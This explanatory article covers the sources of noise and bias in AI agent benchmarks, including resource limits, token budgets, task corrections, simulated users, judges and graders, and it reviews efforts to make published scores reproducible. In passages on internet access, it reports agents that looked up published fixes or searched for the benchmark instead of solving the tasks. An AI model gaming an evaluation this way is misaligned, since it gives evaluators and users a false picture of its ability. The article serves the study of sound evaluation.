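Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. It reports crash rates for three of the settings.

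| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended figures, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended figures | 2.1% | about +2 points |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the limits prevented most of the crashes but barely raised the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limits altogether reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of that gain. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run test suites that had not fit in memory before.

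In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, which represents how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing large data-science libraries, which exceeds a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to use little memory, and a loose one removes that advantage.

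The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserve and the ceiling for each task, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a ceiling of three times the recommended figures. However, noisy scores can easily satisfy this rule. The two-point rise in the table had a p-value of 0.40, which in an ordinary two-sided test implies a standard error of slightly more than two points, so the true effect could be as large as six points.

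A team using Harbor can treat the amount of memory a task specifies as a reservation, a limit, both or neither. By default, the container provider determines which applies, according to Harbor's *Managing Resources*. With the same command, a container can therefore be killed on one provider's machines and keep running on another's.

### Time and tokens

How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on how fast the server produces text. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write up to 90,000 tokens in half an hour, but only 45,000 at half that speed. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its service was slower at busy times, though it did not measure the effect.

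*Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the latest version of the benchmark, avoids most of this problem by giving every task eight hours, which leading models rarely use up. It also set memory and processor limits using Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores. One model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, still ran out of time on some attempts. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

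A token budget is easier to reproduce than a time limit, because it doesn't depend on the server's speed. But the size of the budget strongly affects results. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with ten million tokens or more.

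Low token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. Across 289 programming and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. In one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects comparisons between models, because newer ones gained more from extra tokens. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed at it 80 percent of the time. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. A team that tests successive models with a small budget may therefore miss much of the improvement between them.

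More tokens don't raise scores on every benchmark. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for instance by running code. AISI studied frontier models, so a small open-weight model that makes poor use of a long attempt may gain less.

A budget of ten million tokens is also ambiguous by itself, because an agent can use it for one long attempt, which gives a pass@1, or for ten short ones, which can give a pass@10.

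A team that runs an agent once with a large token budget doesn't need separate runs for smaller budgets. It can record how many tokens the agent had used when it solved each task and calculate the score at any lower limit. This works as long as the agent doesn't adjust its approach to the budget it is given. The large run may still be too expensive. AISI notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

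### Websites, packages and searchable answers

The first version of Terminal-Bench had a task that required downloading a YouTube video. Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution could work one day and fail the next even though the task's files had not changed.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with ready-made images, but these did not hold fixed everything the tasks depended on. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the release that followed Buchanan and colleagues' audit, lists nine tasks that relied on something outside the image that had since changed. An identical container does not help if the agent has to install a package that its maintainers have withdrawn.

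The internet can also make a task easier over time, because people post solutions. Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, had an agent read trajectories from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63 percent of the tasks it solved. Cursor then restricted internet access and hid the projects' version history, which can contain later changes to the code.

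| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 |

Looked-up fixes made up about 55 of Opus's 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, so copying inflated the score much less than the share of copied fixes suggests. Some of the drop may also have occurred because an agent without internet access can't install packages it legitimately needs. The restrictions widened the gap between the two models from 12 points to 19.

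Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect the logs of their leaderboard and found that some agents had searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

Harbor's *Network Policy* describes limiting the agent to a list of sites, as a compromise between open access and none. The tests can have a separate policy. A list that includes a package site keeps most installations working, but the site can still serve a newer version of a package than it did last month. Putting the packages in the image avoids this, although a task's creator can't foresee everything an agent might want to install.

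### When the benchmark itself changes

Correcting a task improves the benchmark but makes old scores harder to use. Besides the nine tasks affected by outside changes, Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected eight whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected the Spark SQL dialect.

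Across 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues found that the corrections in version 2.1 raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.958. Rankings based on version 2.0 were therefore not badly misleading. But someone who compared an old score on 2.0 with a new one on 2.1 could mistake the effect of the corrections for an improvement in the model.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed 19 more tasks and removed eight. Of the eight, two had become too easy, two had public solutions, two prompted models to refuse, and two had quality or compatibility problems. Removing easy tasks lowers the scores of agents that haven't changed. An agent that solved 60 of 100 tasks would fall to 59.2 percent if the benchmark dropped two that it always solved. Removing tasks that a model refused raises that model's score.

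Users can now tell from the benchmark's version number what to do with old results. If the first number in a version such as 4.0.0 changes, the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed, and users have to run the agents again. If the middle number changes, only the grading is affected, so they can regrade saved attempts. If only the last number changes, they can keep their scores.

Terminal-Bench lists pinning a package to one version among the changes that leave old scores valid. That is true only if the package had not already changed between the old run and the pin.

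### Simulated users and judges

Some environments contain a second language model. In τ-bench, it plays the customer the agent has to help, and Harbor supports a simulated user with a configurable model and persona. If a new model plays a user who gives details more readily or loses patience sooner, the agent faces a different task. Saved attempts can't be used for comparison because the agent would have received different messages, so the team has to rerun every agent it wants to compare.

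Replacing a judge takes less effort, since the new one can grade the saved solutions. But the scores will change by different amounts for different agents. If one judge accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones, and its replacement accepts 95 and 15 percent, scores will rise most for the agents with the largest share of wrong solutions.

| Tasks the agent really solved | Score from old judge | Score from new judge |
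|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 47% |
| 80% | 73% | 79% |

The new judge adds eight points to the weaker agent's score and six to the stronger one's. A company can also update a closed judge without changing its name, or withdraw it. An open-weight judge avoids that risk if the team saves its weights, prompt and generation settings.

Long benchmarks can need several of these components at once. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes how Hugging Face tested six open models on Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam. Each task is a container holding a whole project, sometimes with several programs running. An agent makes tens or hundreds of tool calls, and grading may need another container as well as a judge. Rogge ran everything on Hugging Face's servers, with scaffolds that weren't designed for the benchmark, and reports that parts of the system broke during the work.

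### How graders fail

A test script can accept work that doesn't do what the task requires. Hugging Face built an example for its guide to agent benchmarks, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026). PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), gives the results.

The example adapts a public Terminal-Bench task to an imagined physics laboratory that studies graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The agent receives a Raman spectrum, which records how a sample scatters laser light, and must fit a curve to each peak. The ratio of two peaks' sizes indicates how many defects the sample has. To test the grader, the developers wrote a script that skipped the fitting and read off the peaks' heights. It got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it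 full marks. The developers therefore made the grader also check the fitted values for each peak.

Graders can also make more basic mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that τ-bench counted some empty replies as successes, and that SWE-bench Verified had too few tests to catch every wrong fix. It estimates that faults in benchmarks' tasks and grading can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100 percent in relative terms. Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find graders that accept empty replies, because any task it passes has a broken grader.

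Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI gives the example of a test that requires an implementation detail the instructions never mention. An agent that copies the project's own fix could pass such a test while a sound original solution fails, which may have contributed to the high scores in Cursor's test with open access. In its audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

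A task that no agent can solve is particularly suspect, because it may be broken. When Terminal-Bench's developers assembled Harbor-Index, a collection of hard tasks, they had to separate the difficult tasks from those with a missing file or contradictory tests. After the corrections in Terminal-Bench 2.1, every task was solved by at least one agent.

A score of zero doesn't show why an attempt failed. In Hugging Face's example, gpt-oss-120b made three attempts at each of eight tasks and succeeded in 11 of 24, or 46 percent. Of the 13 failures, 11 left no result file to grade and only two were due to a wrong fit. When the model did produce a file, the contents were correct 11 times out of 13. The trajectories therefore suggest that the model has trouble finishing the task, whereas the score alone would suggest that it is bad at fitting peaks. With only eight synthetic spectra, neither rate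 is a precise estimate.

### Which failures should count

Infrastructure problems can also leave tasks unscored. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0 percent. Its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 66.8 percent, if it failed the other 23 tasks, to 71.4 percent, if it solved them all.

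Leaving out crashed attempts can also bias the score. Suppose an agent makes 500 attempts, solves 250 and loses 29 to crashes, about the rate Anthropic saw with strict limits. Its score is 50.0 percent if the team counts the crashes as failures and 53.1 percent if it leaves them out. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Anthropic found that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

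Rerunning every crash can unfairly raise an agent's score. An agent might crash in half its attempts by choosing a method that uses too much memory, and succeed in the other half with a method that uses less. Its true success rate is 50 percent, but one retry after each crash would raise its score to 75 percent. A reasonable rule is to rerun only the crashes that would have happened whatever the agent did.

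| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The container didn't start, or the provider refused a request | Rerun the attempt |
| The agent exceeded a stated memory, time or token limit | Grade the work it left and don't rerun |
| The agent never wrote the required file | Count a failure |
| The test script crashed or couldn't download a package | Repair the script and regrade |
| The task was impossible or its tests were wrong | Correct it, then rerun or regrade every agent |
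| The agent copied a published answer | Discard the result and rerun with restricted access |
| The model refused the task | Count a failure, but report refusals separately |

The second row assumes that every agent had the same limits and that a slow server didn't use up the time. Reaching a limit doesn't always mean failure. On a Harbor results page for GPT-5.4, one attempt ran out of time after 35 minutes and still earned full marks, because the required work was already in the container.

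Error messages don't always show which row applies. If the test script crashes, the cause may be a fault in the script or something the agent did to the container, and someone has to read the trajectory to find out. Harbor doesn't retry anything by default. If retries are switched on, the default settings still exclude agent timeouts and missing grades, so an agent doesn't automatically get a second chance in those cases. Harbor can also regrade saved attempts.

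Inspect offers similar choices. AISI's *Handling Errors* explains how to retry a failed item, score whatever state the agent had reached, and fail a whole run that has too many errors. Its example allows errors on up to 10 percent of items, which would be 50 tasks on SWE-bench Verified. A team trying to detect a difference of two or three points needs a much lower threshold.

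## What must be published for others to check a result?

To check a score, an outsider has to know how the evaluator ran the model, and that information is usually missing. The EvalEval Coalition, a research community, collects published results in Every Eval Ever. By May 2026, according to Batzner and colleagues, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 reporting formats. The platform that ran the model is unknown in more than 98 percent of its rows.

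### Two ways to count missing settings

The 98 percent figure is a micro-average, which counts every row equally. A macro-average is the average of the 31 formats' individual shares, so a small format counts as much as a large one. Suppose one format has 9,900 rows, none of which name the platform, and another has 100 rows, all of which do. The share of rows that name the platform is 1 percent as a micro-average and 50 percent as a macro-average.

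In the real collection, the macro-average for the platform is 27 percent. The table gives macro-averages for other fields too.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the score | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |

The micro-average describes a result picked at random, and here it depends heavily on one source because 71 percent of the rows came from AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. The macro-average describes a typical format.

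The 98 percent figure somewhat overstates the problem. The format has a separate inference engine field for models that evaluators run on their own machines, so the platform field can be blank for a good reason. Hugging Face supplied 12 percent of the rows, apparently all from a leaderboard whose models it ran itself. An evaluator may also have published a setting in a paper's appendix without it being added to the collection.

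### One complete record

An Every Eval Ever record covers the source of a result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores. A second file can hold the individual answers. Suppose Ferncliff, an invented lab, tests Heron-8B, an invented model from the developer Northlake, on GPQA-Diamond, and the model answers 152 of the 198 questions correctly. Ferncliff's record might look like this, with some field names in plain English.

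| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Format version | 0.2.2 |
| | Run | gpqa-diamond/northlake/heron-8b/1790812800 |
| | Date of the test | 30 September 2026 |
| | Record created | 1790812800 (1 October 2026, in seconds since 1970) |
| Source | Type | Evaluation run, not copied from a paper or leaderboard |
| | Evaluator | Ferncliff, third party |
| | Harness | Inspect 0.3.87 |
| Model | Name | northlake/heron-8b |
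| | Access | Downloaded weights, run with vLLM 0.6.0 |
| Settings | Temperature | 0.6 |
| | Maximum answer length | 32,768 tokens |
| | Reasoning | On |
| | Prompt | Full template |
| | Additional details | Revisions of the weights and dataset, chat template, GPU type |
| Result | Dataset | Idavidrein/gpqa, on Hugging Face |
| | Metric | Accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
| | Score | 0.768 |
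| | Uncertainty | Standard error 0.030, 198 questions |
| Answers | Second file | File name, checksum, 198 rows |

Whether higher or lower scores are better needs its own field, because a score of 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most programming tests.

Each row of the second file holds one question, its correct answer, the model's reply, the answer the scoring program extracted, and the mark. For an agent, the row holds the messages and tool calls instead of a single reply. Suppose nine of Heron's 46 wrong answers had stopped at 32,768 tokens without reaching a conclusion. A reader could work out from the file, but not from the average of 76.8 percent alone, that a longer limit might have raised the score to 81.3 percent at most.

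### Why incomplete and conflicting records stay

A record can be valid with far less than this. One copied from a paper may contain little more than the score, its source, and the names of the model, benchmark and metric. Batzner and colleagues set a low minimum because a stricter one would have excluded many existing results.

The collection keeps results that disagree. It includes LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 as valid records, and the harness field shows why they might differ. The validation program warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them.

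Nobody edits a record after the project accepts it. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a new record, and the old one stays, with a pointer to its replacement, so an analysis that used the old record can still be repeated. Maintainers can mark a record as retracted or disputed, but they don't decide which of two sound runs is right. Anyone who averages the collection has to deal with duplicates first.

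Validation checks the form of a record but not whether its values are correct, so if Ferncliff typed 0.678 instead of 0.768, the program would accept it. The collection also can't supply details that nobody recorded, such as the provider behind the empty Pythia answers in the HELM rerun.

### Evaluation Cards

Most people never look up the settings behind a score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's post about faults in SWE-bench Verified, observes that readers compare a new headline number with the last one even when the test conditions were fundamentally different.

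*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that shows such conditions next to the score. The website combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and merges different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It also traces each score to a particular test. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can learn that this is an accuracy on MATH-500, reported by Artificial Analysis.

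The site calculates four signals from these data:

- **Reproducibility:** whether generation and prompt settings are missing.
- **Completeness:** how much of the expected documentation exists.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or someone else reported the result, and what risks the benchmark's description mentions.
- **Comparability:** whether set-ups or scores differ between reports.

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5 percent of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic reproducibility field, and that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

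Developers disclosed less than outsiders. When both had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders' records had 16.6 percent of the reproducibility fields filled in, and developers' records had none.

The 96.5 percent figure counts a record missing one setting the same as a record missing all of them, so it doesn't show how hard most results would be to repeat. The signal can also miss important omissions. In the paper, its main inputs are temperature, another sampling setting, answer length, prompt and reasoning. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* now also lists the harness and its version, context handling, the test set and the number of attempts. Neither list includes the inference engine or the provider, yet changing the engine alone lowered one model's GSM8K score by almost 17 points in Pape and colleagues' tests.

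The site never estimates missing values, and it keeps developers' and outsiders' results separate. It treats an empty field as information the evaluator did not report. This is wrong if a paper gave the setting and the collection missed it, but readers can submit corrections.

### Community Evals

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 to show scores on the pages where people download models. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and the score also appears on the benchmark's leaderboard. An entry requires only the dataset, the task and the score. The dataset's revision is optional, and there is no separate field for temperature or engine, although the submitter can add notes and a link to the source.

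A benchmark's page can specify how to run the test. An example file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, includes the prompt and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. Anyone who repeats the test exactly therefore depends on a closed model.

Hugging Face's launch announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), promises that "verified" badges prove results can be reproduced. But according to the documentation, *Evaluation Results*, a result needs only a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's job service with Inspect. This is good evidence that someone ran the test with known software, but one run can't show that a second would agree. The documentation describes a fully reproducible standard as something Hugging Face is still building towards.

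A model's developer can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard. Both actions help remove false results, but a developer could also remove an accurate score because it looks bad.

Every Eval Ever contributors can use a converter to send their results to Community Evals for four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the converter flags any score already on the model's page that differs from the new one. It also adds a link to the full record, where readers can find the settings that the short entry leaves out.

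### What "verified" confirms

Evaluation Cards also has a "verified" mark, but with a different meaning. According to EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, the mark appears when an organization submits results through its own Hugging Face account, so a developer could earn it for a score that nobody else has reproduced.

| Mark or check | What it confirms | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
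| Every Eval Ever validation | The record has the right form | Whether the score is true |
| Evaluation Cards, verified | The organization's account supplied the result | Whether anyone can repeat it |
| Evaluation Cards, reproducibility signal | The record includes certain settings | Whether those settings produce the score |
| Community Evals, verified | The test ran on Hugging Face's service with Inspect | Whether a second run would agree |
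| Community Evals, community | Someone proposed the score and the proposal is still open | The score and its settings |
| Community Evals, source | The entry links to logs or another source | Whether the source supports the score |

Ghosh (2026) announced in September, in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*, that AISI and the EvalEval Coalition are working together on reproducible benchmark results. The coalition's Every Eval Ever can already convert logs from AISI's Inspect. The converter copies the harness version, generation settings, tools, limits and sandbox configuration, as well as the judge's name and instructions if the log contains them.

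One row in EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* comes from Arcadia Impact, which ran Grok 2 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, using Inspect 0.3.87. The accuracy is 0.03846, which matches 1/26, so the model may have solved only one task. A reader could check this with the original log. Converting a log preserves this kind of evidence but does not retest the result.

### Official guidance

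Government institutes have also published advice for evaluators. In July, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The guide, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic grading.

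The network's guide builds on AI 800-2, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from which it takes the principles that tests should give comparable results, reflect real use and be affordable. It adds advice for outside evaluators, especially on how to bring out a model's best performance. It refers readers to NIST for agent evaluations, which it does not cover, and for more detail on choosing objectives and benchmarks.

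The network's guide covers documentation in its chapters on planning and running a test. It has no chapter on reporting and doesn't cover the interpretation of results. The guide recommends that evaluators include their objectives in the report and document what each benchmark claims to measure. If they adjust the prompts or scoring after seeing early results, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

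That last recommendation covers how the final settings were chosen, which a list of those settings would leave out. If an evaluator tries ten prompts and reports only the best result, luck will tend to inflate the score, as it does when a team picks the best of many datasets. Another team could then use exactly the published settings, get a lower score, and not be able to tell why.

The guide also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. A developer following that code needs to disclose the evaluation settings and also have evidence that the result can be repeated.

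### Open answers and private tests

Publishing more of a result makes the test easier to spoil. Ferncliff's second file would let anyone check Heron's marks, but it would also put 198 questions and their answers online. If another developer trained on the file, its models could score higher without being better at science. Publishing successful agent trajectories carries the same risk because they contain working solutions.

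The international network therefore suggests keeping a benchmark's questions, answers or both private. Hugging Face acknowledges that Community Evals won't stop developers training on test sets, and still considers closed evaluations with published results crucial. But outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers, as they could with MMLU, and they have to trust its owner to run it the same way for every model.

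There are several compromises between publishing everything and publishing only a score.

| What the evaluator publishes | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Score and settings | Whether two set-ups match | Individual marks |
| Questions without answers | Whether the questions are clear and relevant | The answer key |
| A code and a mark for each question | Whether two models had the same questions, and which ones each got right | The questions and the key |
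| Questions, answers and replies | All of these | Whether later models trained on them |

Every Eval Ever allows the first option because its file of individual answers is optional. Developers can also hold out some public benchmarks until the model is finished, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3, but that can't prevent the questions from entering training data.

The third option would preserve much of the statistical value of the answers while keeping the test private. Every Eval Ever already has a suitable code, the hash that Batzner and colleagues used to match items in the HELM rerun. Nobody can recover a question from its hash, but two evaluators with access to the private test can confirm that they used the same items. With the marks, a reader can also make a paired comparison of two models. The current format doesn't quite allow this option because it also requires the text of each question.

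### What a check costs

Even when every setting is published, few outsiders can afford to repeat many results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the whole collection would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on model prices. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark and only 20 output tokens per question, and call the estimate conservative.

Twenty tokens are enough for a short answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands. At their middle price of $15 per million output tokens, 1,000 answers cost 30 cents at 20 tokens each and $150 at 10,000 tokens each. Evaluating agents can cost even more. In the collection's examples from CORE-Bench Hard, testing one model in one scaffold cost between $68 and $412.

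Rescoring saved answers is the check that takes the least compute, but it can't reveal a faulty inference engine or a misreported setting. To look for those, an outsider can rerun a random sample of the questions. Publishing the original score for each question makes that sample much more informative.

Publishing the mark for each question lets others check a result by rerunning fewer questions. Suppose a model scored 70 percent on 1,000 questions, and a faithful rerun changes 4 percent of the marks, with equal gains and losses. That is roughly what Verma saw when only prefix caching changed. If an outsider reruns 100 questions and compares the score with the published average, the difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, mostly because the sample may be easier or harder than the full test. With the original marks for the same 100 questions, the standard error is 2.0 points. Getting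 the same precision without the marks would take about 370 questions.

Rerunning 100 questions would probably catch a fault that lowers a score by ten points, but it can't settle a dispute over one or two points. Even so, if the evaluator published the marks they already have, an outsider could do this check for about a quarter of the price.
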